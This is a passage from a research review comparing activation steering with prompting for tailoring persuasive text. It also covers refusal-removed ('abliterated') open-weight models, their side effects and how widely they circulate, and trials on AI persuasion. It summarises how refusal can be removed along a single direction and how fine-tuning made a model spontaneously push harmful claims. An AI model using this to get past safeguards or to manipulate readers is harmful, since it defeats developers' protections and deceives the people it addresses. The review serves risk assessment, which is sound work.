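Chang and colleagues measured how often the Qwen model tried to persuade a user without being told to, both with steering and after fine-tuning. They used 600 claims in six categories, from harmless facts to plainly harmful proposals such as kidnapping. A simulated user expressed doubt about each claim, and an AI judge decided whether the model's reply tried to change the user's mind, not whether it succeeded.

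The researchers steered the model with vectors for evil, flattery and making things up. They also built a vector for persuasion from 36 pairs of examples with and without a persuasion attempt. With all four vectors, the rate of attempts to promote plainly harmful claims stayed at zero. In the other categories, the changes were small and went in both directions. For example, when they steered single layers, the vector for making things up raised attempts to promote conspiracy theories from 24 to 28 percent.

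Fine-tuning had much larger effects. After training on stereotypically evil answers, the model tried to persuade users of plainly harmful claims 82 percent of the time, up from zero. The rate for conspiracy theories rose from 23 to 70 percent. For harmless facts, it fell from 91 to 6 percent. Training on the 1,014 truthful arguments raised the rate to 59 percent for conspiracy theories and 4 percent for plainly harmful claims, although they contained nothing harmful.

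One explanation is that fine-tuning trains the model on complete answers and adjusts weights throughout the network, while steering only adds fixed vectors. But Chang and colleagues tested one model with few vectors and strengths, so a different vector might have had more effect. The result is also more relevant to accidents than to deliberate misuse, because a propagandist can ask a model to persuade and doesn't need it to do so spontaneously. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which both open and closed models often tried to persuade people of harmful claims when prompted to.

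### Benchmarks of steering against prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model express a given concept. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. The benchmark's main tests use 500 concepts taken from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features. An AI judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for answering the user's request and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

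score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A response with 2 points for concept and relevance and 1 for fluency scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the score is zero, so a method gets no credit for expressing a concept in broken text. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, list these results for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2:

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
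|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Best steering method in the original benchmark | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

The difference of means, the method behind most of the identity and culture vectors, scored less than a third as high as prompting. Sparse autoencoders scored even lower, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underestimated them. When they used labelled examples to select and label the features, steering came close to the LoRA score, though that would still be below prompting.

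Cui and Chen also found that steering was not consistently better than a prompt with ten worked examples. Adding steering to such a prompt improved accuracy by up to 3.2 percent on tests of social bias, 4.3 percent on moral questions and 18.1 percent on tests of truthfulness and flattery. An operator could therefore benefit from using both, even where steering alone works less well than a prompt.

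### Traits and identities

Bas and Novak's experiments suggest why steering works well on some targets and badly on others. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had GPT-4.1 rate from 0 to 100 how strongly the responses showed each behaviour.

| Target | Steering | Prompting a Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
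| Persona archetypes, such as a vegan advocate or a religious person | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A trait like extraversion affects the style of almost every sentence, so adding a constant vector can produce it. To sound like Marie Curie, a model must also use facts about her life and work. A prompt with her name lets the model retrieve those facts, while a vector may change only the style.

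A false national or political persona needs the right tone, but it also has to mention the right places, politicians and grievances. Steering can get such details wrong. Veselovsky and colleagues found errors in which a vector led the model to the right region but the wrong country's dance or recipe. Country vectors did succeed in stories, which shows that steering can supply some local knowledge, at least when researchers use many layers and adjust the strength for each country. Bas and Novak steered at a single layer, and they acknowledge that other layers might suit the difficult targets better.

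They also found no easy way to predict which vectors would work. Across the 50 behaviours, steering success had almost no correlation (−0.045) with the distance between the average activations for positive and negative examples. Someone with 20 audiences would have to test 20 vectors by reading the text each one produces, which adds to the labour that accounts for most of the cost.

Steered responses averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, while prompted responses averaged about 88 for coherence and 79 to 82 for relevance. These averages cover all trials, so if they include the very strong steering that Bas and Novak also tried, they exaggerate the damage that a user who avoided such strong steering would see.

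### Damage to the text

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) measured how much damage steering does at different strengths. They had 13 models (0.6 to 70 billion parameters) summarize conversations, news reports and scientific papers, and used difference-of-means vectors to change the summaries' topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading level.

As steering strength increased, the models' output first included made-up facts that suited the direction. Summaries steered towards positive sentiment sometimes included happy events that were not in the source, and negative steering produced made-up bad news. At higher strengths, the text broke down into repeated words associated with the direction. Steering for reading level produced far fewer made-up facts than steering for sentiment, presumably because it changes the wording more than the content.

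Repetitive text would be as useless to a propagandist as to anyone else. Invented facts would be less of a problem for a propagandist than for a newspaper, and some might even help. But the propagandist would not choose which facts the model invents, and a claim that readers can easily disprove could expose a fake account.

Prompts had almost no effect on quality. They gave weaker control than steering in small models but about equal control in larger ones, so the case for steering weakens as open-weight models improve. Large models tolerate steering better than small ones do, but they benefit even more from prompting.

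Combining prompting with steering gave the strongest control and the best balance between control and quality. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the combination needed about a third of the steering strength to shift sentiment by the same amount as steering alone. Weaker steering damages quality less, so a skilled operator would probably use a vector to reinforce a prompt.

Yang and colleagues found further damage when they switched languages. They prepared each method in English and then measured how much of its overall benefit remained with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish:

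retention = average gain in the other languages / gain in English

In the smaller Gemma 2 model, retention was 1.00 for prompting, 0.92 for LoRA and 0.46 for difference-of-means steering. With steering, the concept carried over almost completely to the other languages, but the text lost more relevance and fluency than it did in English. The loss of relevance, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency was 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the others.

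This qualifies the earlier finding that country and political vectors built from English text also work in other languages. Those experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions, which can detect a changed answer but not worse writing. Poor fluency in the target language would be a serious drawback for a foreign influence operation.

### Steering that adapts to each input

Most of the unfavourable results come from fixed vectors, and defenders of steering can reply that newer methods adapt the push to the text. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, began by measuring what a prompt does to a model's activations. It changes them strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. They therefore trained a small formula that sets the strength for each token from its activation h:

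h' = h + α × max(0, w · h + b) × v

Training determines w and b as well as the direction v. If w · h + b is 1.2 at one token and −0.4 at the next, the method adds 1.2αv to h at the first token and leaves h unchanged at the second.

This method outscored prompting on AxBench when applied at every layer, by 0.871 to 0.731 in the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 to 1.075 in the larger one. It also outscored prompting slightly on three personality traits in two Llama models, and by a wider margin in a Qwen model (84 to 72 out of 100). Results for formatting instructions were mixed. In the larger Gemma model, prompts produced the right format 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the best steering method.

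Much of the gain over simple steering seems to come from better training and more layers rather than from adapting to each token. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained constant vectors in the same way and applied them at every layer, the vectors did almost as well on the personality traits and scored 0.783 and 1.053 on AxBench.

The training also depends on successful prompting. For the personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte prompted the model to show the trait, kept the coherent responses that showed it, and trained the vectors to imitate the prompt's effect on the activations. An operator who followed this approach would already have a prompt that worked. The vectors could make the effect somewhat stronger or more consistent, but they would not let the operator generate a kind of text that prompting could not produce.

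*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the steering direction instead of the strength. The method clusters the example activations, computes several directions for the same concept, and chooses the one that best fits the current input. On questions that invite common misconceptions, it improved a combined score for truthful and informative answers by an average of 34 percent across six models, compared with 17 percent for the best of the older methods.

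They also tried to make a Llama model turn left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones. The unmodified model did so 12 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent with the best fixed vector and 51 percent with the new method. The margins of error on the last two figures are 5 and 8 points, so it is uncertain whether the new method improves on the fixed vector here. The test did not include a prompt that asked for a right-leaning version.

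In another experiment, which did include prompts for comparison, the model had to divide money between itself and a stranger while showing a trait such as selfishness or concern for the common good. The new method strengthened the traits by 292 percent on average, compared with 272 percent for a prompt that only named the persona and 460 percent for one that also explained how such a person decides. The researchers treat the detailed prompt as an artificial upper limit because it reveals the criteria, but a real operator could write such a prompt.

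Sun and colleagues removed the need to collect examples for each new audience. They trained a second network on about 16,000 descriptions of concepts, and it can now generate a vector from a new description and the text that the model is working on. A capable team could do this demanding training once and share the result. But prompting also requires only a description, and it scored higher. On descriptions that the network had not seen in training, prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091 for the two Gemma models, while the network scored 0.608 and 0.934.

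Yang and colleagues compared many of these newer methods with prompting on a wider set of side effects, combining 11 measures that included fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. In both Gemma models, any steering method that increased concept expression more than their main prompting method also caused more side effects. In English, the method of Heyman and Vandeputte raised concept expression in the smaller model by 1.31 points out of 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but it reduced relevance by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

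Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the user. A propagandist may not care if a model gets worse at mathematics, so an average over 11 measures overstates the drawback for them. They would care whether its replies are relevant, because a fake account that ignores what other people have written is easy to spot.

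## Models with refusal removed

Most comparisons of steering with prompting use requests that a model will carry out. Developers train chat models to refuse others, such as requests for slurs or election disinformation, and a culture direction doesn't by itself undo that training. A model steered towards Turkey may well still refuse to write hate speech. Someone who wants such text could download a refusal-removed model, an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. People who share these models often label them "uncensored" or "abliterated".

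### What refusal blocks

Refusal is a small obstacle to ordinary political writing. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that leading models declined between 1 percent (GPT-5.5) and 10 percent (Grok 4.3) of requests in a test of political even-handedness. A propagandist who wants a one-sided article about taxes can therefore usually get it from an unaltered model.

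Refusal matters more when a request is plainly harmful. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 refusal-removed models on prompts about topics such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. The models complied with 80 percent of the requests on average, compared with 19 percent for unmodified models. These averages cover several topics, so the difference for disinformation alone could be larger or smaller.

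Giving a model an identity can also affect how often it refuses. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) repeated a classic psychology experiment with an open-weight OpenAI model. In the experiment, participants divide rewards between members of arbitrary groups. In one version of the task, the model refused 23.8 percent of the time without a persona, 2.5 percent with an agreeable persona and 1.9 percent with a disagreeable one. The experiment tested only these two personas, set through the prompt, on a fairly mild task, so it doesn't show whether a steering vector for a nationality or a political party would have the same effect.

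Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced refusal in the models they studied largely to one direction, although *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Newer releases do not uniformly resist its removal better than their predecessors, as Young (2026) found in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*

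### Bias hidden by refusals

Refusals can make a model look fairer than it is. If a model declines to say which nationality is most likely to commit fraud, a bias test may count the refusal as a neutral answer. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) suppressed refusals in ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and asked 4,800 such questions. Each question named a role and offered ten groups to choose from. Some roles were admirable, some criminal, and some neutral, such as "a person who drinks water".

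A model with no preference would choose each group 10 percent of the time. The researchers report how far a group's share departs from that:

fairness deviation = (share of answers − 10%) / 10%

A deviation of 800 percent therefore means the model chose the group 90 percent of the time. The table converts some of the paper's examples into shares.

| Model | Role | Most frequent choice | Share of answers |
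|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Strong job candidate | American | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Prisoner likely to reoffend | Black | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Terrorist | Muslim | 90% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Organized crime kingpin | Russian | 97% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Person who sleeps at night | White | 83% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Genocidal dictator | Vladimir Putin | 97% |

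All ten models departed significantly from an even distribution, and newer or larger models were not consistently fairer. But the last two rows show that the measure captures more than prejudice. There is no stereotype that White people sleep at night, so Qwen was probably defaulting to the most common group in its training text. Choosing Putin from a list of politicians is a judgement about one person's record, and an even spread across ten politicians would not be the ideal answer.

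Forced choices can also exaggerate a weak preference. Suppose a model gives "Russian" a probability of 0.19 and each of nine other nationalities 0.09. If it always outputs its most likely answer, it will choose "Russian" every time.

Before any intervention, the two Llama 2 models answered fewer than 20 percent of the questions, while Llama 3.1 answered 92 percent and the Qwen2.5 models about 86 percent. A question counted as answered if any of several attempts gave a valid answer, so the models refused individual attempts more often than these percentages suggest. The first three rows of the table come from a model that already answered most such questions, so removing its refusals would give a user little that they couldn't get by asking again.

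Suppressing refusals might itself have introduced bias. To check, Himelstein and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 a standard bias test with and without the intervention, and found only small changes. The score for bias about appearance, for example, went from 15.5 to 15.1. They did not run this test on the other nine models, and they suppressed refusals temporarily instead of testing the altered models that people download.

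The results are weak evidence of how a model would treat an individual job applicant. Llama 3.1 most often named Black people as likely reoffenders, yet in the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, models that judged one résumé at a time tended to favour Black candidates. Employers do not normally ask a model which of ten races makes the best employee. The hidden preferences are more relevant to someone who wants text that insults a group, because that person would ask such crude questions directly.

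### Side effects on other decisions

Removing refusal may also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had original and refusal-removed versions of a Gemma model and a Qwen model use the same briefings to predict whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. Each version made five predictions per stock per week, for a total of 5,400.

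The refusal-removed Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the refusal-removed Qwen 7.4 points more often, but neither gained forecasting skill. Refusals can't explain the gap, because the two original models made all 10,800 of their predictions without refusing. The market's rise during most of this period can't explain it either, because each modified model read the same evidence as its original, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell (9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen).

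Other effects were less predictable. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's stated confidence rose by 0.109 after refusal was removed, while Gemma's fell by 0.008. When asked to argue against their own decision, both altered models wrote more but used fewer words of doubt. All the altered models came from one supplier, and the test used one task, in Polish, with one assigned role. Fafuła notes that the optimism could be part of a more general positivity or agreeableness.

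In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) found signs of such agreeableness in an NVIDIA model. With refusal removed, the model answered yes more often to statements on both sides of the dispute over Taiwan's status. If this effect is common, a lender that switched to a model with refusal removed might approve more applicants from every group. That could change who gets a loan without widening the gap between groups, although neither study tested loan decisions.

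Altered models can also have defects. Fafuła discarded one complete set of results because the altered Gemma came with an outdated file that garbled the instructions. A user who did not check for this could mistake the file's effects for those of refusal removal.

### National positions that remain

Some users expect a refusal-removed model to be free of political bias as well. Ko tested this with pairs of statements about Taiwan, one consistent with the position of the Republic of China (ROC), whose government administers Taiwan, and the other with the position of the People's Republic of China (PRC). Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and states openly that the ROC position is his own. The score for a pair is

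score = P(yes to the ROC statement) − P(yes to the PRC statement)

If a model answers yes to the first question in a pair with probability 0.7 and to the second with probability 0.2, its score is 0.5. Scores can range from −1 to 1. Ko asked each question in English, in Traditional Chinese characters (used in Taiwan), and in Simplified characters (used in mainland China). The two Chinese versions had the same wording. The table shows average scores on 16 question pairs about sovereignty.

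| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA model, original | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| NVIDIA model, refusal removed | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Qwen model, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen model, refusal removed | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| Qwen model, refusal removed, with a four-sentence prompt | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

In the NVIDIA model, the choice of characters had a far larger effect than removing refusal. In Qwen, the two effects were similar in size. The original Qwen refused 23 of 27 questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The altered version refused none, but still used official PRC terms such as "political turmoil" without attribution. It also still agreed that Taiwan is part of the PRC, with a probability between 0.77 and 0.98 depending on the script or language.

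Removing refusal therefore changes which questions a model will answer, but it changes the model's position less reliably. To make this Qwen model write as a supporter of Taiwan's government, someone would still need to supply that viewpoint with a prompt or a direction.

### How many such models circulate

The largest recent survey is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). It searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for repositories (project pages that hold files) published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 12,360 repositories connected with refusal removal. Of these, 3,471 held original altered models, 8,164 held compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers, 547 held blends of several models, and 178 held datasets.

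Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average, usually in other people's accounts, so copies can survive if a site deletes the original. About 89 new originals appeared each month before November 2025, and about 338 each month afterwards.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended a refusal-removed model. General chatbots made up 37 percent of them, cybersecurity tools 16 percent, and document-processing software another 16 percent. The company classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, such as those for fraud or writing malware. Propaganda was not among the main categories.

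Other counts differ because they measure different things. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted models with one particular label, of which there were about 600 in 2024. Sokhansanj searched for keywords, including "roleplay", which can also describe a harmless model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used software that examined the models and datasets each model was built from and inferred whether it lacked safeguards.

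| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public | Models labelled "abliterated" | Over 6,000 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories that matched safety-related keywords | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models inferred to lack safeguards | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Repositories for altered models, copies, blends and datasets | 12,360 |

Any count of these models would contain errors. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort 17,727 search results and did not measure its error rate. The survey by Lin and colleagues includes a base model with over 19 million downloads from the French company Mistral. Mistral had released it without moderation, so nobody had needed to remove any refusals.

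### What the counts cannot show about use

A repository count measures supply. Ten compressed copies of one model add ten repositories but no new ability, and some repositories may have no users. Downloads are a better sign of demand, and in Sokhansanj's data, the top 20 providers accounted for nearly 86 percent of them.

But download counts don't measure the number of users either. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for certain files, and its *Publisher Analytics* states that the standard figures do not remove repeat downloads by the same person. A hobbyist who downloads the model to a new rented cloud computer every day for a month could add 30 to the total, while a propagandist who downloads it once and uses it to run 500 fake accounts would add one.

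Nobody can monitor a model on a private computer, so most evidence of how people use models with refusal removed comes from public traces. In three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to such models, mainly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Michigan Public describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research explosives. It also describes legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. There is less evidence about propaganda, although at least one documented influence operation has used these models. Forum posts and public code also over-represent people who talk about what they do, and covert operations have good reason not to.

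### What a culture direction adds once refusals are gone

With an ordinary model, steering has one clear advantage over prompting because it involves no written request for the model to refuse. In the mortgage experiments by Tripathy and Buckmann, Gemma refused an explicit instruction to deny Black applicants, but adding a race vector still changed its decisions. If a model with refusal removed follows the instruction, steering loses this advantage. Easy access to such models therefore makes steering less useful to a malicious user, though it increases the total risk from open weights.

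Refusal removal might also make steering more effective. When Hu, Yang and colleagues steered a Llama model toward right-wing answers, its last layers replaced a political answer with the start of a neutral reply. Without this behavior, steering might affect the output more. But prompting for a right-wing answer would become more effective for the same reason, so steering would not necessarily gain an advantage over prompting.

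Ko's experiments come closest to showing what a direction adds to a refusal-removed model. He built a vector for the ROC position and added it to the altered NVIDIA model. On eight new pairs of statements, the average score rose by 0.05 in Traditional characters, 0.06 in Simplified characters and 0.04 in English. Reversing the vector moved the model towards the PRC position by 0.07 to 0.11. A vector for the contrast between the two scripts changed almost nothing, although it distinguished Traditional prompts from Simplified ones.

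The four-sentence prompt raised the altered Qwen's scores by 0.73 to 1.10. This is not a direct comparison, because the models and statements differed and the NVIDIA model had less room to improve, with scores of 0.65 to 0.79 before steering. One way to allow for the different starting points is to calculate how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered:

share of distance covered = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

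In Simplified characters, the vector covered (0.71 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 17 percent, of the distance to 1, and the prompt covered (0.95 + 0.15) / (1 + 0.15), or 96 percent. In the other two conditions, the vector covered about a fifth to a quarter of the distance and the prompt more than nine tenths.

The test gave the prompt an advantage because the prompt stated some of the facts being tested. It also measured yes-or-no answers, and a model that agrees with a position may still argue for it clumsily. Country vectors did better in Khanuja and colleagues' story tests, where adding one to a short country prompt helped. A propagandist with a refusal-removed model might therefore gain some local detail from a vector, but a more detailed prompt could provide some of it with less work.

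## Whether tailoring a message to a group makes it more persuasive

Steering a model with a direction for a country or a party can give a text more local detail or a stronger slant, but this helps a propagandist only if the text then persuades more people. Steering researchers have hardly tested whether it does. Political scientists and psychologists have run many trials of messages tailored with prompts and fine-tuning instead of directions, and their results indicate how much a propagandist could gain from tailoring by any method.

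Most trials test only tailoring, which is different from posing as a member of the reader's group. A message tailored to Catholic farmers might discuss grain prices and quote the Pope without any claim about who wrote it. Someone who writes "as a Catholic farmer myself" claims to belong to the group, and readers may trust that person whatever the argument is.

### The largest experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then discussed the issue with a model by text for nine minutes on average. The model argued for a set position, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. Afterwards, participants rated the statements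 again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation:

effect = average final agreement after persuasion − average final agreement in the control group

If the averages were 58 and 50, for example, the effect would be 8 percentage points.

The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's first rating and written explanation to the prompt. The second was to fine-tune models on conversations, about half of which came with this information and details such as age, gender, education and party. The third was to train a separate model to use these details when choosing among possible replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

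Other changes had larger effects. The effect was 8.34 points with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible and 10.60 points with an instruction to supply facts and evidence.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations | 0.3 (could be zero) |
| Personalization | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing to train the model | 1.6 |
| Instruction to supply information | 2.3 |
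| Reward model that chooses an open model's replies | 2.3 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |

Moral reframing, one of the eight strategies, was an instruction to connect the model's position to the participant's core moral values. It was less persuasive than the basic instruction. A propagandist might use a value direction to make the same kind of connection.

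The reward model here was trained to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model chose the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, which at least matched a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could make highly persuasive models from open weights. However, their reward model was a version of GPT-4o that they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service on 56,283 conversations with opinion ratings. Anyone repeating this covertly would need comparable data and a model that nobody else monitors.

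Personalization may have added so little because a conversation is already tailored. A participant who objects to the cost of a policy says so, and the model can answer that objection without knowing the person's age or party. The evidence on written messages is no more favorable, although one-way messages such as social media posts lack this built-in tailoring and so might benefit more from personalization. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 tailored political messages to as many as nine personal attributes. On average, the tailored messages worked no better than a well-written generic one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

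### Studies that found a gain

Salvi and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger effect in a study of 900 people who debated either GPT-4 or another person. Some of the persuaders received demographic data about their opponent. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, cite a success rate of 64.4 percent for GPT-4 with this data, and odds of persuasion 81.2 percent higher than for a human without it. These appear to be the same result, because a success rate of 64.4 percent has odds of 0.644 / 0.356, or 1.81, which is 81 percent higher than the odds of 1 in an even contest.

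In this comparison, the persuader differs as well as the personal data. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) reports that GPT-4 without the data also did better than human debaters in that study, although not significantly. Some of the 81 percent may reflect the difference between GPT-4 and a person. But *Tailored Truths* also reports that the data significantly improved GPT-4's results and did not help human debaters, so tailoring probably contributed something.

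Timm and colleagues had 33 people debate four versions of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and read two static texts. The most persuasive version, which combined personalized arguments with invented statistics, moved participants toward its position 51 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for a human-written text. With 33 participants, this is a difference of about six people. The two conditions also differed in author, format and use of false statistics. In the large UK experiment, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, so the format alone could explain much of the gap.

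*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written and human-written advertisements, both tailored to the viewer's personality. The 400 participants preferred the AI's version 51.1 percent of the time, which is consistent with no difference. This shows that a model can tailor an advertisement about as well as a person can, but not that tailoring helps, because the study didn't test a generic advertisement. In a second study, the advertisements used general appeals such as authority and scarcity instead, and the 800 participants preferred the AI's version 59.1 percent of the time.

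In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues tested messages matched to the reader's ideology, and people rated the matching messages as more persuasive. A reader one standard deviation more liberal than average was willing to give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician who used liberal messages instead of conservative ones. The gain over a neutral message may be smaller, since a conservative message could put liberals off.

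| Study | What the tailored text was compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The same models without personal data | Change of opinion | 0.43 points more |
| Argyle and colleagues | A generic AI message | Change of opinion | No clear difference |
| Salvi and colleagues | Human debaters without personal data | Opinion after a debate | Odds 81 percent higher |
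| Timm and colleagues | A static text by a human | Any shift toward the argument | 51 against 32 percent |
| Meguellati and colleagues | Tailored advertisements by humans | Preferred advertisement | 51.1 against 48.9 percent |
| Matz and colleagues | Messages for the other political side | Ratings and stated donations | Small gains |

The studies that isolate tailoring and measure opinions find little or no benefit, while the larger gains come from comparisons that also changed something else. A small trial could also easily miss an effect of 0.43 points or greatly exaggerate it. That estimate comes from 76,977 participants and has a margin of error of 0.21 points. Because margins shrink with the square root of the number of participants, a similar experiment with 1,000 people would have a margin of roughly 0.21 × √(76,977 / 1,000), or 1.8 points, which is about four times the effect.

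Dalmiere and colleagues designed a trial large enough to detect an effect the size of the one Salvi and colleagues had reported. In the trial, 835 Americans read texts about ten political issues. GPT-4 tailored its texts to each reader's age, education, politics and stated values, but they changed opinions no more than neutral texts did (0.055 against 0.056 on the rating scale). The researchers also took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed and trained it on conspiracy websites. Its texts changed opinions by 0.103, and by 0.178 after further fine-tuning on persuasive arguments.

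Fine-tuning therefore helped in this trial, although it produced no reliable gain in the UK experiments. The results may differ because Hackenburg and colleagues began with models already trained to hold a conversation, while a model trained on conspiracy websites probably had more room to improve. All the AI texts that Dalmiere and colleagues used were personalized, so the gain from fine-tuning is not evidence that personalization helps.

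Tailoring might work better with information that people do not volunteer. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot data on users' heart rates and pupil sizes during a debate. Opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations when it had the data and 12 of 46 when it did not. But only 24 people took part. When the chatbot had the data, it also had instructions to infer the user's state and adapt its tone, so the data and the instructions may both have contributed.

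### The cost of a wrong guess

Anyone who tailors messages will sometimes misjudge the reader. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured the effect of such mistakes with fundraising posts for cancer charities. They divided readers into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each reader saw generic posts, posts tailored to their own group, and posts tailored to a group unlike theirs, and could donate part of a 10-cent bonus.

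Tailoring a message to a group can make it more persuasive, but not reliably. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and posts tailored to the wrong group raised less. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received an average of 13.7 percent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts and 11.0 percent for posts tailored to the wrong group.

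The second experiment also gives some idea of how much an authentic voice helps. In its human-written tailored posts, people addressed readers of their own age group, gender, politics and religiosity. Readers rated these posts 4.53 out of 7 for persuasiveness and generic human-written posts 4.40, a difference that was not significant. If real members of a group gain so little by writing for people like themselves, a model that imitates them well may not gain much either. However, age and politics are only part of a group's identity, and a 280-character post leaves little room for a distinctive voice.

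For AI-written posts, a mistake cost more than a correct guess gained. Caffier and colleagues scored each "like" as 1, each neutral response as 0 and each "dislike" as −1. In the second experiment, the averages for AI posts were 0.68 when tailored correctly, 0.65 when generic and 0.46 when tailored to the wrong group. If p is the share of readers whose group the sender guesses correctly, tailoring does better than a generic post only when

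0.68p + 0.46(1 − p) > 0.65

This requires p to be above 86 percent. The figure is rough, because the gain of 0.03 was not statistically significant and the mismatched posts were written for people who differed from the reader in most or all attributes. A propagandist who got only the reader's age wrong might lose less.

Steering could add its own errors. For example, the Turkish vector made the model mention a dance from other countries in the region. A reader from Turkey might see such a text as meant for someone else.

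### Volume of information

In the UK experiments, information affected persuasion more than tailoring did. Each additional factual claim, true or false, was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this explanation by comparing models with skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations with AI models, ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers.

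The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Compared with a neutral conversation, the models also raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 percent of a £1 bonus, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 percent of it.

A model lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. The limits cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it then did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, open questions or the other person's values did no better than those who relied on facts. These results again suggest that the quantity of argument matters more than its fit with the audience. A typed instruction can increase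 that quantity, but it is not obvious that a culture direction would.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checks rated 62 percent of one GPT-4o version's claims as accurate when it was told to supply information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Using the reward model with open models lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. The false claims themselves do not seem to have caused the gain in persuasion, since a large Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Invented statistics may therefore have helped Timm and colleagues' chatbot only by giving it more to say.

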